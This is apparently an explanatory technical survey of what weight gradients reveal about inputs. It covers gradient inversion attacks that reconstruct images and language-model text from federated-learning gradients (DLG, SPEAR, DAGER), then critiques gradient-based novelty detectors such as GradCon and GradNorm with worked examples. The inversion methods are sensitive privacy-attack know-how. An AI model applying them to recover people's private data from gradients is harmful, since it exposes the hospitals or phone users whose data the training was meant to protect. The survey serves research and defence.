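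Geiping and colleagues demonstrated this loss with two convolutional networks. One padded each image with zeros, as is usual, which gives the network a cue to where the edges are. The other treated the left and right edges as joined, and the top and bottom edges too, so shifting the image made no difference. They recovered a good copy of the image from the first network's gradient, but the image they recovered from the second's showed the object in displaced pieces.

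A language model applies the same weights to every token, which is a word or part of a word. Katz and colleagues show that the gradient of a layer is the sum of one outer product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens in the text. The rank can be lower if some of the layer's inputs are linear combinations of others, or if some of the error signals are.

A sum of outer products does not determine the products. Take a layer without biases and a text of two tokens, for which the layer's inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose that each token's error signal happens to equal its input. The two outer products have a single 1 each, on the diagonal, and they add up to the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Now replace the inputs by (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, again with error signals equal to the inputs. The outer products are

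rows (½, ½) and (½, ½)

rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½)

and their sum is the same matrix as before. No analysis of this gradient could reveal which pair of inputs produced it.

A bias gradient would separate these two cases, because the error signals add up to (1, 1) in one and (√2, 0) in the other, but in general it removes only part of the ambiguity. *SPEAR* (2024) and its successor, *SPEAR++* (2025), describe the problem for a batch of images, whose gradients training programs add together in the same way. Suppose there are fewer products than the layer has inputs, and fewer than it has outputs. Suppose also that no image's layer input is a combination of the others, and that no error signal is either. The matrix then determines the layer inputs only up to an unknown mixing. Replacing the true inputs with combinations of them leaves the matrix unchanged if the error signals undergo the opposite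 mixing.

The gradient preserves the span of the layer inputs, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them, as long as no error signal is a combination of the others. Otherwise, part of the span can be lost. If the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both had the error signal (1, 0), the gradient would have two identical rows, (1, 0) and (1, 0), and would preserve only the direction of the inputs' sum, (1, 1). In the earlier example, where the two error signals differ, the span is the whole plane, so knowing it rules out no inputs. But in a layer with thousands of inputs, a short text spans only a small part of the space, so knowing the span rules out most possible inputs.

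### Recovering images and text from gradients

Computer security researchers have measured how much of an input can be recovered from its gradient in practice. They study federated learning, in which hospitals or phones train a shared model by sending gradients to a server instead of their data. Trying to reconstruct the data from those gradients is called gradient inversion. If the reconstruction succeeds, the gradient and the network's weights together contained enough information to find the input. Failure is less conclusive, because the information might be there and the search method too weak to use it.

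The search in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) starts with random noise as a guess at the input and its label. A program computes the gradient for this guess, then adjusts the guess to reduce the squared distance between that gradient and the real one. The method recovered small photographs, house numbers and faces with only a few wrong pixels, and most of the wording of sentences given to BERT, a language model. All of these networks had random weights, and the image network used a smooth function in place of the ReLU to make the search easier. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.01 to the gradient stopped the method, as did setting more than about 20% of the entries to zero.

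Geiping and colleagues then tried trained networks. They compared the directions of the two gradients instead of the distance between them, and added a mild preference for smooth images. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a higher number means a closer copy. On a small untrained network, matching by distance reached 46 decibels and their method only 18. On a trained ResNet, a much deeper image classifier, matching by distance fell to 7 decibels and produced nothing recognisable, while their method reached 14 and produced recognisable pictures. The trained network's gradients therefore still contained information about the image that matching by distance had failed to recover.

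With a trained 152-layer ResNet and full-size ImageNet photographs, the quality of the reconstructions varied widely. Two photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, were reconstructed clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan had almost nothing usable in it. Objects were often moved from their original positions, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. The reconstructions also looked more like typical members of the class than the photographs did. A grouse, for example, had bluer feathers than in its photograph. So a convincing detail in a reconstruction may come from what the network learned about the class rather than from the image.

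Text is easier to recover exactly, because a model has a fixed vocabulary and each token has a known embedding vector. *DAGER* (2024) checks whether each vocabulary token's embedding lies in the span, described above, of the first attention layer's gradient. The embedding of a token in the text passes this test, and any other embedding almost certainly fails, provided that the text has fewer tokens than an embedding has entries and that no error signal is a combination of the others, which usually holds in practice. The method then finds the word order by extending partial sentences one token at a time and applying the same test to the second attention layer's gradient.

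For a batch of 32 texts totalling 391 tokens, the first test reduced GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second layer narrowed these to the correct 32. In a single trial with one text of 512 tokens, the method recovered the whole text. The method reaches its limit when the number of tokens approaches the width of the embedding. The table gives the percentage word overlap between the recovered and original texts for batches of film reviews.

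| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 (width 768) | LLaMa-2 7B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-2's gradient runs out of independent directions between 32 and 64 reviews, after which nearly every embedding passes the test. The wider model still has unused directions at 128 reviews. Training GPT-2 further on the reviews changed the result very little, so the result depends mainly on the width of the layer and the number of tokens.

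Images have no vocabulary to test against, so *SPEAR* and *SPEAR++* use the ReLU to undo the mixing. The ReLU blocks the error signal wherever a unit's sum was negative, so about half of the entries in the true error signals are zero. A wrong mixing almost never produces so many zeros, so the programs search for the one that does, then use the bias gradient to determine the scale. *SPEAR* was the first method to recover whole batches exactly, but its running time grew exponentially with batch size and was already too long for 24 images. With a faster search, *SPEAR++* recovered all 100 test batches of 150 small photographs from a fully connected network with layers 4,000 units wide. It recovered only 7% of batches of 210. Since 210 is far below 4,000, the gradient probably still determined those images, but the search failed to find them.

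Studies from 2026 also find that recovery gets worse as more material goes into one gradient. *MineGrad* (2026) tests gradients from LoRA, a technique that trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights. Across five text collections, the share of tokens recovered fell from at least 97.8% with 8 texts in a batch to between 42% and 52% with 64. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) describe the mixing of signals as one of the main obstacles, though they still extracted meaningful text from batches of 128. For single texts given to BERT, *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) recovered nearly all tokens at lengths up to 40, but just over 70% at lengths up to 55. It attributes the decline to each token contributing less to the gradient of a longer text. Some of the decline may instead be due to its search method, since a different method recovered 512 tokens from GPT-2.

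Images can't always be recovered well from gradients either. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested three networks that locate objects in pictures, YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, and all three resisted reconstruction when their gradients were computed in training mode. It's unclear how much information about the picture those gradients contain.

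These experiments are encouraging for gradient signatures because a signature describes one input at a time, which is the easiest case in all of them. However, most of what survives in the gradient is information about the input. If a sentence can be read off word for word from its gradient, the gradient is a very complete record of a sentence we already had. The uniform DNA model of Jaakkola and Haussler has the same problem, since its gradients specified every letter of a fragment although the model had learned nothing.

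### Inputs the network already handles well

Every entry in a weight gradient has the error signal as a factor. If a language model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, the error signal at that token is −0.5. If it gives a probability of 0.99, the error signal is −0.01, fifty times smaller, and backpropagation carries that reduction through all the layers. At a probability of 1, the whole gradient is zero. The weight gradient is therefore least informative about the tokens a network predicts best. A model that completes a sentence correctly and with near certainty must be using some stored knowledge, but the gradient for that completion is almost zero.

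Geiping and colleagues point out that inputs whose gradients are all zero can't be distinguished by their gradients. In practice, training stops before the loss reaches zero, and their reconstructions from trained networks show that the direction of a short gradient can still hold enough information to recover a recognisable image. Gradients lose the ability to distinguish inputs gradually, and a signature based on length loses it sooner than one based on direction.

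One of their experiments shows that the missing information is still present but hidden. They swapped two rows of weights in a trained classifier's final layer, along with the matching biases, which exchanged the meanings of two classes. Images that the network had classified correctly now counted as errors. Those images' gradients became longer, and the reconstructions improved. The images and the activations below the final layer were unchanged, but a larger error signal now multiplied those activations. An artificial target, such as Lee and colleagues' combined label, can have the same advantage over the correct label.

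The direction also becomes less reliable as the error shrinks. In a network with several outputs, the weight gradient combines the output gradients in proportions set by the remaining error at each output. Charpiat and colleagues note that when the training labels contain random mistakes, the errors left at the end of training point in random directions. The gradient of a well-fitted example may then depend more on a mistake in its label than on how the network processes the example. This is one of their reasons for preferring output gradients.

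An output gradient doesn't contain the error signal, so it doesn't vanish when the answer is right. In the one-weight model, it is still 3 when a target of 6 makes the loss gradient zero. For a classifier, the choice of output matters. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the gradient of a probability fades with confidence just as the gradient of a loss does. The gradients of raw class scores don't fade this way, but they are partly arbitrary, like the saliency maps made from such scores. The difference between two raw scores avoids both problems, because any amount added to every score cancels out.

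Output gradients have drawbacks too. They require choosing an output, much as weight gradients require choosing a target. They also contain no information about the target, so they cannot show whether the network's answer was right.

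## What do an autoencoder's gradients show about unfamiliar images?

An autoencoder uses an encoder to compress an image into a short code and a decoder to rebuild the image from that code. The autoencoder that Kwon and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 compresses the 3,072 values of each image into a code of 576. A code that short cannot preserve every possible image, so the autoencoder can reproduce its training images well only by relying on what they have in common. It should reconstruct images that lack those common features less accurately. This is why many researchers detect unfamiliar images by their reconstruction error, typically squared and averaged over the pixels.

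Kwon and colleagues also used variational autoencoders, which have a second loss, the latent loss. It penalises codes that deviate from a standard Gaussian distribution, and an unfamiliar image may have an unusual code as well as a bad copy. Both losses can be computed without backpropagation, so gradients are worth the extra computation only if they separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than the losses do.

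### How the reconstructable images would have to move

An image with two pixels is a point in a plane, and an image with 3,072 values is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The copies an autoencoder can produce form a surface in that space. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2019) call this surface a manifold in *Distorted Representation Space Characterization Through Backpropagated Gradients* and draw it as a flat plane for simplicity. In their picture, the autoencoder projects every image onto the plane. A familiar image lies close to the plane and an unfamiliar one further away, and the reconstruction error measures this distance.

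Kwon and colleagues claim that the weight gradient shows how the surface would have to move to include the new image. They add that two images can have the same projection, and therefore the same code, but different gradients. AlRegib and Prabhushankar's conference tutorial *Robust Neural Networks* (2024) repeats the claim about movement and also describes gradients as a measure of the distance between new data and what the network has learned.

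An autoencoder for two-pixel images is enough to check these claims. Suppose the encoder multiplies the two pixels by the weights (1, 0) and adds the products, so the code is a single number, the first pixel. The decoder multiplies the code by its own weights, also (1, 0), to produce the copy. An input (x₁, x₂) has the code x₁, the copy (x₁, 0) and the error (0, x₂). The images the autoencoder can reconstruct exactly are those on the horizontal axis.

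If the loss is half the squared error, backpropagation gives

decoder gradient = −(input − copy) × code = (0, −x₁x₂)

The encoder's gradient is zero for every input because the error is vertical and the decoder's weights are horizontal. The weight gradient therefore comes entirely from the decoder.

For the input (1, 1), the decoder's gradient is (0, −1). A small training step raises the decoder's second weight, which tilts the line of reconstructable images upwards, towards (1, 1). For (1, −1), the gradient is (0, 1), and the line tilts downwards. The two inputs have the same code, copy and loss, but their gradients point in opposite directions, which is the kind of information that Kwon and colleagues describe. The errors at each pixel, (0, 1) and (0, −1), also contain this information, but it is lost when they are squared and summed.

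The claim about distance fails. All three inputs in the table lie at a distance of 1 from the line.

| Input | Copy | Length of the error | Length of the decoder gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The input (0, 1) has nothing in common with the images on the line, and the autoencoder reproduces none of it, but its gradient is zero. The code is 0, so changing the decoder's weights has no effect on the copy. Changing the encoder's second weight makes the code nonzero, but the decoder then puts it in the wrong pixel. Improving the copy takes both changes at once, and the gradient measures only the effect of changing one weight at a time. If both second weights rise from 0 to 0.1, the copy becomes (0.1, 0.01) and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.9901.

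Most real decoders have biases, and a bias gradient contains the error but not the code. Adding biases to the example changes the three lengths to 1.41, 2.24 and 1, so none is zero any more. But the input that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct at all still has the shortest gradient. A long gradient requires large activations in the decoder as well as a large error, and an unfamiliar image won't necessarily produce both.

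### Gradients from ordinary autoencoders

The 2019 study tested gradients on two tasks. One was image quality assessment, which aims to predict how bad a distorted picture looks to people. Three members of the team had earlier developed UNIQUE, a method that compares an autoencoder's activations for the distorted picture and the original. Kwon and colleagues kept UNIQUE's preprocessing and training but compared projections of the two pictures onto the decoder's gradients.

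On TID2013, a database of distorted pictures with human ratings, the Spearman correlation between predicted and human rankings rose from 0.860 to 0.865, where 1 means identical rankings. This difference was not statistically significant in the study's own test. The study compared the two methods on two databases with three kinds of correlation, and the only significant difference of the six was a rise in linear correlation from 0.872 to 0.908 on the other database, MULTI-LIVE. The method also needs the undistorted original, which is not available for an unfamiliar image.

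In the other task, which was closer to detection, Kwon and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on clear pictures of traffic signs. They then trained a separate classifier to distinguish clear signs from signs with Gaussian blur, and tested it on signs with six other distortions. The classifier's input was the code, the decoder's gradient of the reconstruction error, the encoder's gradient of the latent loss, or both gradients. The table gives its accuracy in percent. The study's text swaps the names of the two gradients, but the formulas beside its results show which is which.

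| Distortion | Code | Reconstruction gradient | Latent gradient | Both gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost colour | 56.51 | 70.24 | 56.18 | 62.67 |
| Codec errors | 62.01 | 60.64 | 63.94 | 64.76 |
| Noise | 84.72 | 68.59 | 83.04 | 87.57 |
| Lens blur | 93.49 | 89.08 | 94.51 | 95.26 |
| Dirty lens | 93.70 | 90.83 | 94.08 | 95.71 |
| Rain | 94.10 | 92.57 | 94.74 | 95.85 |

The two gradients together did better than the code for every distortion, but usually by only two or three percentage points. The reconstruction gradient alone, which the geometric claim is about, did worse than the code for five of the six distortions. It did clearly better only when the signs had lost their colour, and adding the latent gradient made that result worse.

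Kwon and colleagues attribute the high accuracy on the last three distortions to a difference in gradients, which are disorderly for blurred images and similar to one another for clear ones. But the code also reached at least 93% on these three. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had trained on blurred signs, and lens blur, dirt and rain remove fine detail in much the same way.

A year later, *Novelty Detection Through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks* tested unconstrained gradients on a wider range of images. Kwon and colleagues trained an ordinary variational autoencoder on the fives in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured the length of the gradient in the decoder's first layer. The gradient lengths for fives and for other digits overlapped less than the reconstruction errors or the latent losses did. So gradient length can help distinguish unfamiliar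 images in an ordinary autoencoder, at least for one digit and one layer.

In their main experiment, they gave the gradients themselves to a small classifier, so that it could use direction as well as length. They trained a separate autoencoder and classifier for each class, treating that class as familiar and all others as unfamiliar. Since no unfamiliar images were available for training, they made substitutes by adding noise to the familiar ones. The table compares this classifier's AUROC, averaged over ten classes, with those of two others that used the reconstruction error at each pixel or the latent loss for each entry of the code. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

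| Images | Reconstruction error | Latent loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.230 | 0.718 | 0.953 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.818 | 0.741 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.542 | 0.562 | 0.582 |

The gradient classifier's lead on MNIST is unimpressive because the two classifiers it beat were weak and did not make the best use of the activations. An AUROC of 0.230 means that the classifier ranked the images backwards, and reversing its scores would have given 0.770. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the digits fill too little of the picture and that noisy digits were poor substitutes for unfamiliar ones. Their GradCon paper, which divides the data slightly differently, lists a variational autoencoder that reached 0.970 on MNIST without gradients.

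On CIFAR-10 photographs, the advantage nearly disappeared, and the gradient gave the best result for only four of the ten classes. The gradient did better on distorted traffic signs, with an average AUROC of 0.746, and beat both alternatives for all five distortions at every severity level. Gradients from an ordinary autoencoder help detect some unfamiliar images, but these experiments give little reason to expect much from them on varied photographs.

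### Training the gradients to agree

The team's best-known method, GradCon (short for "gradient constraint"), changes the autoencoder instead of relying on the gradients that ordinary training produces. During training, the program computes the gradient of the reconstruction error for each layer of the decoder. Before it updates the weights, it compares this gradient with the average of the gradients from all earlier training steps. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The gradient loss is

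L_grad = −(average cosine over the decoder's layers)

The program adds a small multiple of it to the reconstruction error L and updates the weights to reduce the sum:

training loss = L + 0.03 × L_grad

Familiar images should end up with gradients that point along the average, while unfamiliar images, which played no part in training, should have gradients that point elsewhere. The same quantity then serves as a warning score, with four times the weight:

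score = L + 0.12 × L_grad

Suppose a layer has two weights and an average training gradient of (1, 0). A new image with the gradient (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.89 with that average, and one with the gradient (−1, 2) has a cosine of −0.45, so the second image counts as less familiar. Multiplying either gradient by ten would not change its cosine. The gradient part of the score therefore measures only how closely the gradient's direction matches the average, although Kwon and colleagues motivate the method by saying that unfamiliar images require more drastic updates.

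Under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, the running average of the gradients is the net movement of the weights since the start of training, reversed and rescaled. Each step moves a weight by minus the step size times the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, gradients of 12, 10 and 8 move a weight from 5 to 3.8, then to 2.8 and then to 2. The average gradient is 10, which is also the total decrease of 3 divided by 0.1 × 3, the step size times the number of steps. This holds only roughly for GradCon, because Kwon and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight. The cosine therefore roughly measures whether training on a new image would move the decoder's weights further in the direction they have already moved from their random starting values. That direction would differ in an autoencoder with different starting weights.

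The constraint also conflicts with minimising the average reconstruction error. Where that error is lowest, the gradients of the training images add up to zero, as Fisher scores do at a maximum-likelihood fit, so the gradients cannot all point in nearly the same direction. If they did, a small step against that direction would reduce the error on every training image, and the average would not be at its minimum. GradCon's training therefore creates the alignment that its score measures, and the score does not describe an ordinary autoencoder.

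### Problems with the theoretical argument

Kwon and colleagues justify the method with the Fisher kernel. They treat the decoder as a probability model, so its gradients are Fisher scores up to sign. They then argue that, for good detection, the kernel should be larger between training data and unfamiliar images than between training data and familiar images. In slides for the paper, the first author calls these two quantities distances.

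However, as the earlier Gaussian example showed, the kernel is a signed similarity, not a distance. Comparing a new image with the summed scores of the whole training set does not help either. Those scores sum to zero at the best fit, so the kernel is zero for any new image, familiar or not.

GradCon departs from the argument by leaving out the Fisher information matrix and dividing by the lengths of the gradients. It also gives a higher warning score to an image whose gradient is less like the training gradients, which is a sensible way to use a similarity but the opposite of what the argument recommends. The theory does support the weaker conclusion that Fisher scores can differ between familiar and unfamiliar data, so they are worth trying as features.

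The geometric version of the argument has a separate problem. Kwon and colleagues expect the gradients of familiar images to lie along the surface of reconstructable images and those of unfamiliar images to be perpendicular to it. But the surface lies in the space of pixel values and the gradient is a list of weight changes, so an angle between them has no meaning until someone converts the weight changes into changes of the image.

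The linear autoencoder allows this conversion. A training step of size s on the input (2, 1) raises the decoder's second weight by 2s, which moves the copy from (2, 0) to (2, 4s). This movement is at right angles to the line, as expected for an unfamiliar image. The input (3, 0.1) lies almost on the line, so it should count as familiar. Its gradient is (0, −0.3), and a training step moves its copy from (3, 0) to (3, 0.9s), also at right angles to the line. Both copies move in the same direction, but at different speeds.

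### How well the constrained gradients detect unfamiliar images

GradCon might detect unfamiliar images well regardless of its justification. Kwon and colleagues trained a separate model on each CIFAR-10 class and tested it on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar photographs. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the ten classes.

| Network | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.564 |
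| Autoencoder with constraint | Reconstruction error | 0.554 |
| Autoencoder with constraint | Gradient loss | 0.661 |
| Autoencoder with constraint | Both (GradCon) | 0.664 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | Latent loss | 0.583 |
| Variational autoencoder with constraint | Gradient loss | 0.647 |

The gradient loss was much better than the reconstruction error, and combining them added almost nothing. The comparison didn't include a gradient score from an ordinary autoencoder, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using gradients and how much from training them to agree. The closest evidence is the novelty-detection paper, which got 0.582 with unconstrained gradients from a variational autoencoder. It scored the gradients differently, but the gap between 0.582 and 0.647 suggests that the constraint accounts for much of the improvement.

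The results also differ widely between classes, with cars and trucks accounting for 60% of the average gain over the ordinary autoencoder. Reconstruction error had AUROCs of 0.353 for cars and 0.390 for trucks, so it tended to rate other objects as more familiar than the cars or trucks the autoencoder had trained on. This is probably because a bird or plane against a plain sky is easy to copy, whatever the autoencoder has learned. The gradient loss reached 0.619 for cars and 0.709 for trucks, but did slightly worse than reconstruction error for birds, cats and dogs. Its AUROC was at least 0.5 for every class. This is an advantage because someone with only familiar images for training cannot know in advance when reconstruction error will rank images backwards.

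Even so, the two groups of photographs remained hard to tell apart. In the paper's supplement, Kwon and colleagues plotted the scores of all the images and calculated what share fell where familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped. It was 88.9% for the reconstruction error and 76.5% for the gradient loss.

The improvements were larger for distorted traffic signs. In *Characterizing Missing Information in Deep Networks Using Backpropagated Gradients*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) reported an average gain over activations of 0.361, compared with 0.093 on CIFAR-10. In the GradCon paper, which tested eight distortions at five levels of severity, the gain over an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error ranged from 0.089 for snow to 0.612 for rain. The gradient loss beat that error even at the mildest level of every distortion, but the constrained autoencoder's reconstruction error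 beat the gradient loss at the three mildest levels of snow.

An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.612 means the reconstruction error scored at most 0.388, which is below chance. The autoencoder therefore tended to copy rainy signs better than clear ones, probably because rain removes fine detail. As with cars and trucks, much of the gradient's advantage here comes from the failure of the reconstruction error. Reversing the reconstruction error would have raised its AUROC to at least 0.612, but nobody could have known to do this without seeing some rainy signs.

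Kwon and colleagues also scored three of the distortions with the gradient of one decoder layer at a time. Layer 1 is next to the code and layer 4 produces the image.

| Distortion | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.681 | 0.708 |
| Exposure | 0.859 | 0.811 | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.891 |
| Snow | 0.677 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.693 | 0.702 |

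They expected layers near the code to respond to a picture's content and layers near the output to respond to edges and colours, which these distortions alter. The last layer beat the two middle ones, but the first layer, furthest from the output, was the best single layer for dirty lenses and exposure. On CIFAR-10, where the classes differ in content, the first two layers contributed most, as they had predicted. The combined score was always the highest, which supports using several layers, but the results are weak evidence that each layer responds to a different kind of unfamiliarity.

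### GradCon compared with other detectors

GradCon's average of 0.664 on CIFAR-10 was the highest in its paper, followed by 0.657 for OCGAN, a detector that trains several networks against one another. On MNIST, GradCon scored 0.973, while OCGAN and another detector, LSA, scored 0.975. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 0.934, against 0.933 for the next best, GPND. These differences are too small to rank the detectors. GradCon's lead over OCGAN on CIFAR-10 did hold for every gradient-loss weight from 0.05 upwards that Kwon and colleagues tried, so it did not depend on a lucky choice of weight.

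The stronger argument for GradCon was its small size. It had 230,721 parameters, compared with 6.3 million for a detector called AnoGAN, 6.8 million for GPND and 13.7 million for LSA. It processed an image in 3.08 milliseconds, about half the time GPND took. Kwon and colleagues did not give a size for OCGAN, the closest rival on CIFAR-10.

All of these detectors date from 2020 or earlier. Methods that use features from large pretrained networks have since scored far higher on the same CIFAR-10 test, so as of 2026 GradCon is no longer a leading detector, but it is still interesting for what it shows about gradients.

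GradCon's published results may also be hard to reproduce. Outside researchers fixed some problems in Kwon and colleagues' code and reran it with the paper's settings. They published their results, without peer review, on the website of the software company Weights & Biases. On CIFAR-10, two runs averaged 0.616 and 0.621, better than plain reconstruction error (0.564) but worse than OCGAN and two other detectors in the original comparison. The shortfall was largest for trucks and cars, the classes behind most of GradCon's advantage. In one run, both classes again scored below 0.5, at 0.451 and 0.472.

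The results on MNIST differed more, with averages of 0.802 and 0.799 in two runs instead of the published 0.973. Six digits were close to the published values, but the other four (4, 6, 7 and 9) fell sharply. The AUROC for the digit 6 dropped from 0.994 to 0.47. The outside researchers suggested that the random seed, which the paper does not give, might explain the difference. The seed sets the decoder's starting weights, so it could well affect a score that depends on how those weights change during training. But the two runs agreed to within about 0.03 on every digit, so unless both used the same seed, a difference in the code or the data is more likely.

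## Does gradient size reveal an unfamiliar input to a classifier?

To compute a classifier's weight gradient for an unlabelled image, a researcher has to invent a target. Two research groups did this. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected unfamiliar images to have larger gradients than familiar ones, while Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expected smaller ones. Both groups reported detecting unfamiliar images better than methods based on activations or outputs.

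### The case for larger gradients

Training changes the weights most when the output is far from the target. Lee and AlRegib argue that a fully trained network should need no drastic weight changes for inputs like its training data, so a large gradient should be a sign of an unfamiliar input.

Their target is a "confounding label", one that no training image had. In their illustration, a network trained to recognize dogs and horses receives a picture labeled "car". If the picture shows a dog, the network already has features for it (patterns that its layers detect) and only has to connect them to the new label. If the picture shows something unfamiliar, the network also has to learn new features, which should take a larger change to its weights. In the experiments, the confounding label marks every class as correct at once.

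Lee and AlRegib tested whether unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients, using a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. They compared the average gradient size for each class of digits with the averages for photographs and house numbers. The digits had clearly smaller gradients, though the gap varied across the network. The losses for the digits and the other images overlapped, so the gradients contained information that the loss did not. But class averages hide the variation between single images, and handwritten digits differ from colour photographs in many ways.

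In their main experiments, they recorded the squared length of the gradient for each set of weights and trained a small classifier on these numbers to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't test the prediction, because the classifier can learn to separate the two groups whether the unfamiliar gradients are larger or smaller. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier separated the familiar photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.998. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of each class, reached 0.971. When the unfamiliar images were photographs from TinyImageNet, the Mahalanobis method did better, reaching 0.997 compared with the classifier's 0.932.

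In practice, nobody has examples of the unfamiliar inputs that will turn up, so Huang and colleagues reran the method on an ImageNet classifier with random noise in place of the unfamiliar training images. Its average AUROC on four collections of unfamiliar images was 0.783, compared with 0.863 for their own method. It scored higher than theirs on one of the four, pictures of textures, by 0.842 to 0.811.

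### GradNorm and the case for smaller gradients

Huang and colleagues' method, GradNorm, uses the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's prediction and a uniform target, which gives every class an equal probability. The network's prediction for a familiar image is usually confident, and so far from uniform, so they expected familiar images to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. The GradNorm gradient describes the change that would make the network less sure of its answer, whereas Lee and AlRegib had in mind the change needed to represent the image properly.

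The GradNorm score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for the last layer's weights. A low score suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The method needs no extra training. Huang and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet classifier with four collections of images, one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures, none from ImageNet's classes. The table gives averages over the four collections. Its last column is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

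| Method | What it measures | AUROC | Unfamiliar images let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Probability of the predicted class | 0.793 | 77.0% |
| Energy | Overall level of the raw class scores | 0.827 | 71.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance of activations from each class | 0.620 | 81.7% |
| GradNorm | Size of the last layer's gradient | 0.863 | 54.7% |

GradNorm was the best of the four, but more than half of the unfamiliar images were still classed as familiar. On CIFAR-10 its lead over the energy score was negligible (0.931 to 0.926). It also did worse on larger networks. Among ImageNet classifiers of the same depth, its AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.789 when the layers were three times as wide.

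Gradients from the last layer alone worked better than gradients from all layers together, which scored 0.811. Gradients from each of the four blocks of layers below the last layer scored 0.764, 0.766, 0.781 and 0.851, in order from the input upwards.

### The same score without a gradient

The last layer's score can be written as a short formula. Let h be the list of activations that enter the layer, p the predicted probabilities and C the number of classes. With the uniform target, the error signal for class k is p_k − 1/C. The gradient is the outer product of h and the error signal, so the absolute values of its entries add up to

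score = (sum of |h_i|) × (sum of |p_k − 1/C|)

The first factor is the total size of the activations, and the second is how far the prediction is from uniform, which measures confidence. Both are available as soon as the network has produced its answer, so a program can compute GradNorm without backpropagation.

Huang and colleagues derived this formula and attributed GradNorm's success to its combination of information from the activations and the output. On the ImageNet test, the first factor alone had an AUROC of 0.747 and the second 0.817, compared with 0.863 for their product. Activations can help because they tend to be larger for familiar images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes a similar tendency for activations measured from their average.

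The formula also shows that GradNorm's score doesn't depend on which activations are large or which class the network predicts. So an unfamiliar image that produces strong activations and a confident prediction gets the same score as a familiar image that does so.

### The target can reverse the order

Suppose a network has four classes, so a uniform prediction gives each a probability of 0.25. A familiar image has activations with a total size of 6 and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. These probabilities differ from uniform by a total of 0.72 + 3 × 0.24 = 1.44, so the image's score is 6 × 1.44 = 8.64. An unfamiliar image has activations with a total size of 4 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Its probabilities differ from uniform by a total of 0.15 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.3, so its score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

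Now suppose the target is the class the network predicts, to which it assigns probability p. The absolute value of the error signal is 1 − p for that class, and the absolute values for the other classes add up to another 1 − p, for a total of 2 × (1 − p). The gradient size is then 6 × 0.06 = 0.36 for the familiar image and 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 for the unfamiliar one.

| Input | Uniform target | Predicted class as target |
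|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8.64 | 0.36 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.2 | 4.8 |

Here, changing only the target reverses whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients. The claim that unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients can therefore be judged only once the target is specified.

Huang and colleagues observed the same reversal on real images. With the predicted class as target, familiar images had the smaller gradients, but the two groups overlapped heavily and detection was much worse than with a uniform target. This is probably because the two factors in the formula partly cancel. Familiar images usually have larger activations, but with the predicted class as target their error signal is smaller. With a uniform target, their error signal is usually larger too, so the factors reinforce each other. For example, with the predicted class as target, a familiar image with activations of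 size 6 and a top probability of 0.8 scores 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, and an unfamiliar image with activations of size 4 and a top probability of 0.7 gets the same score, 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. With the uniform target, their scores would be 6.6 and 3.6.

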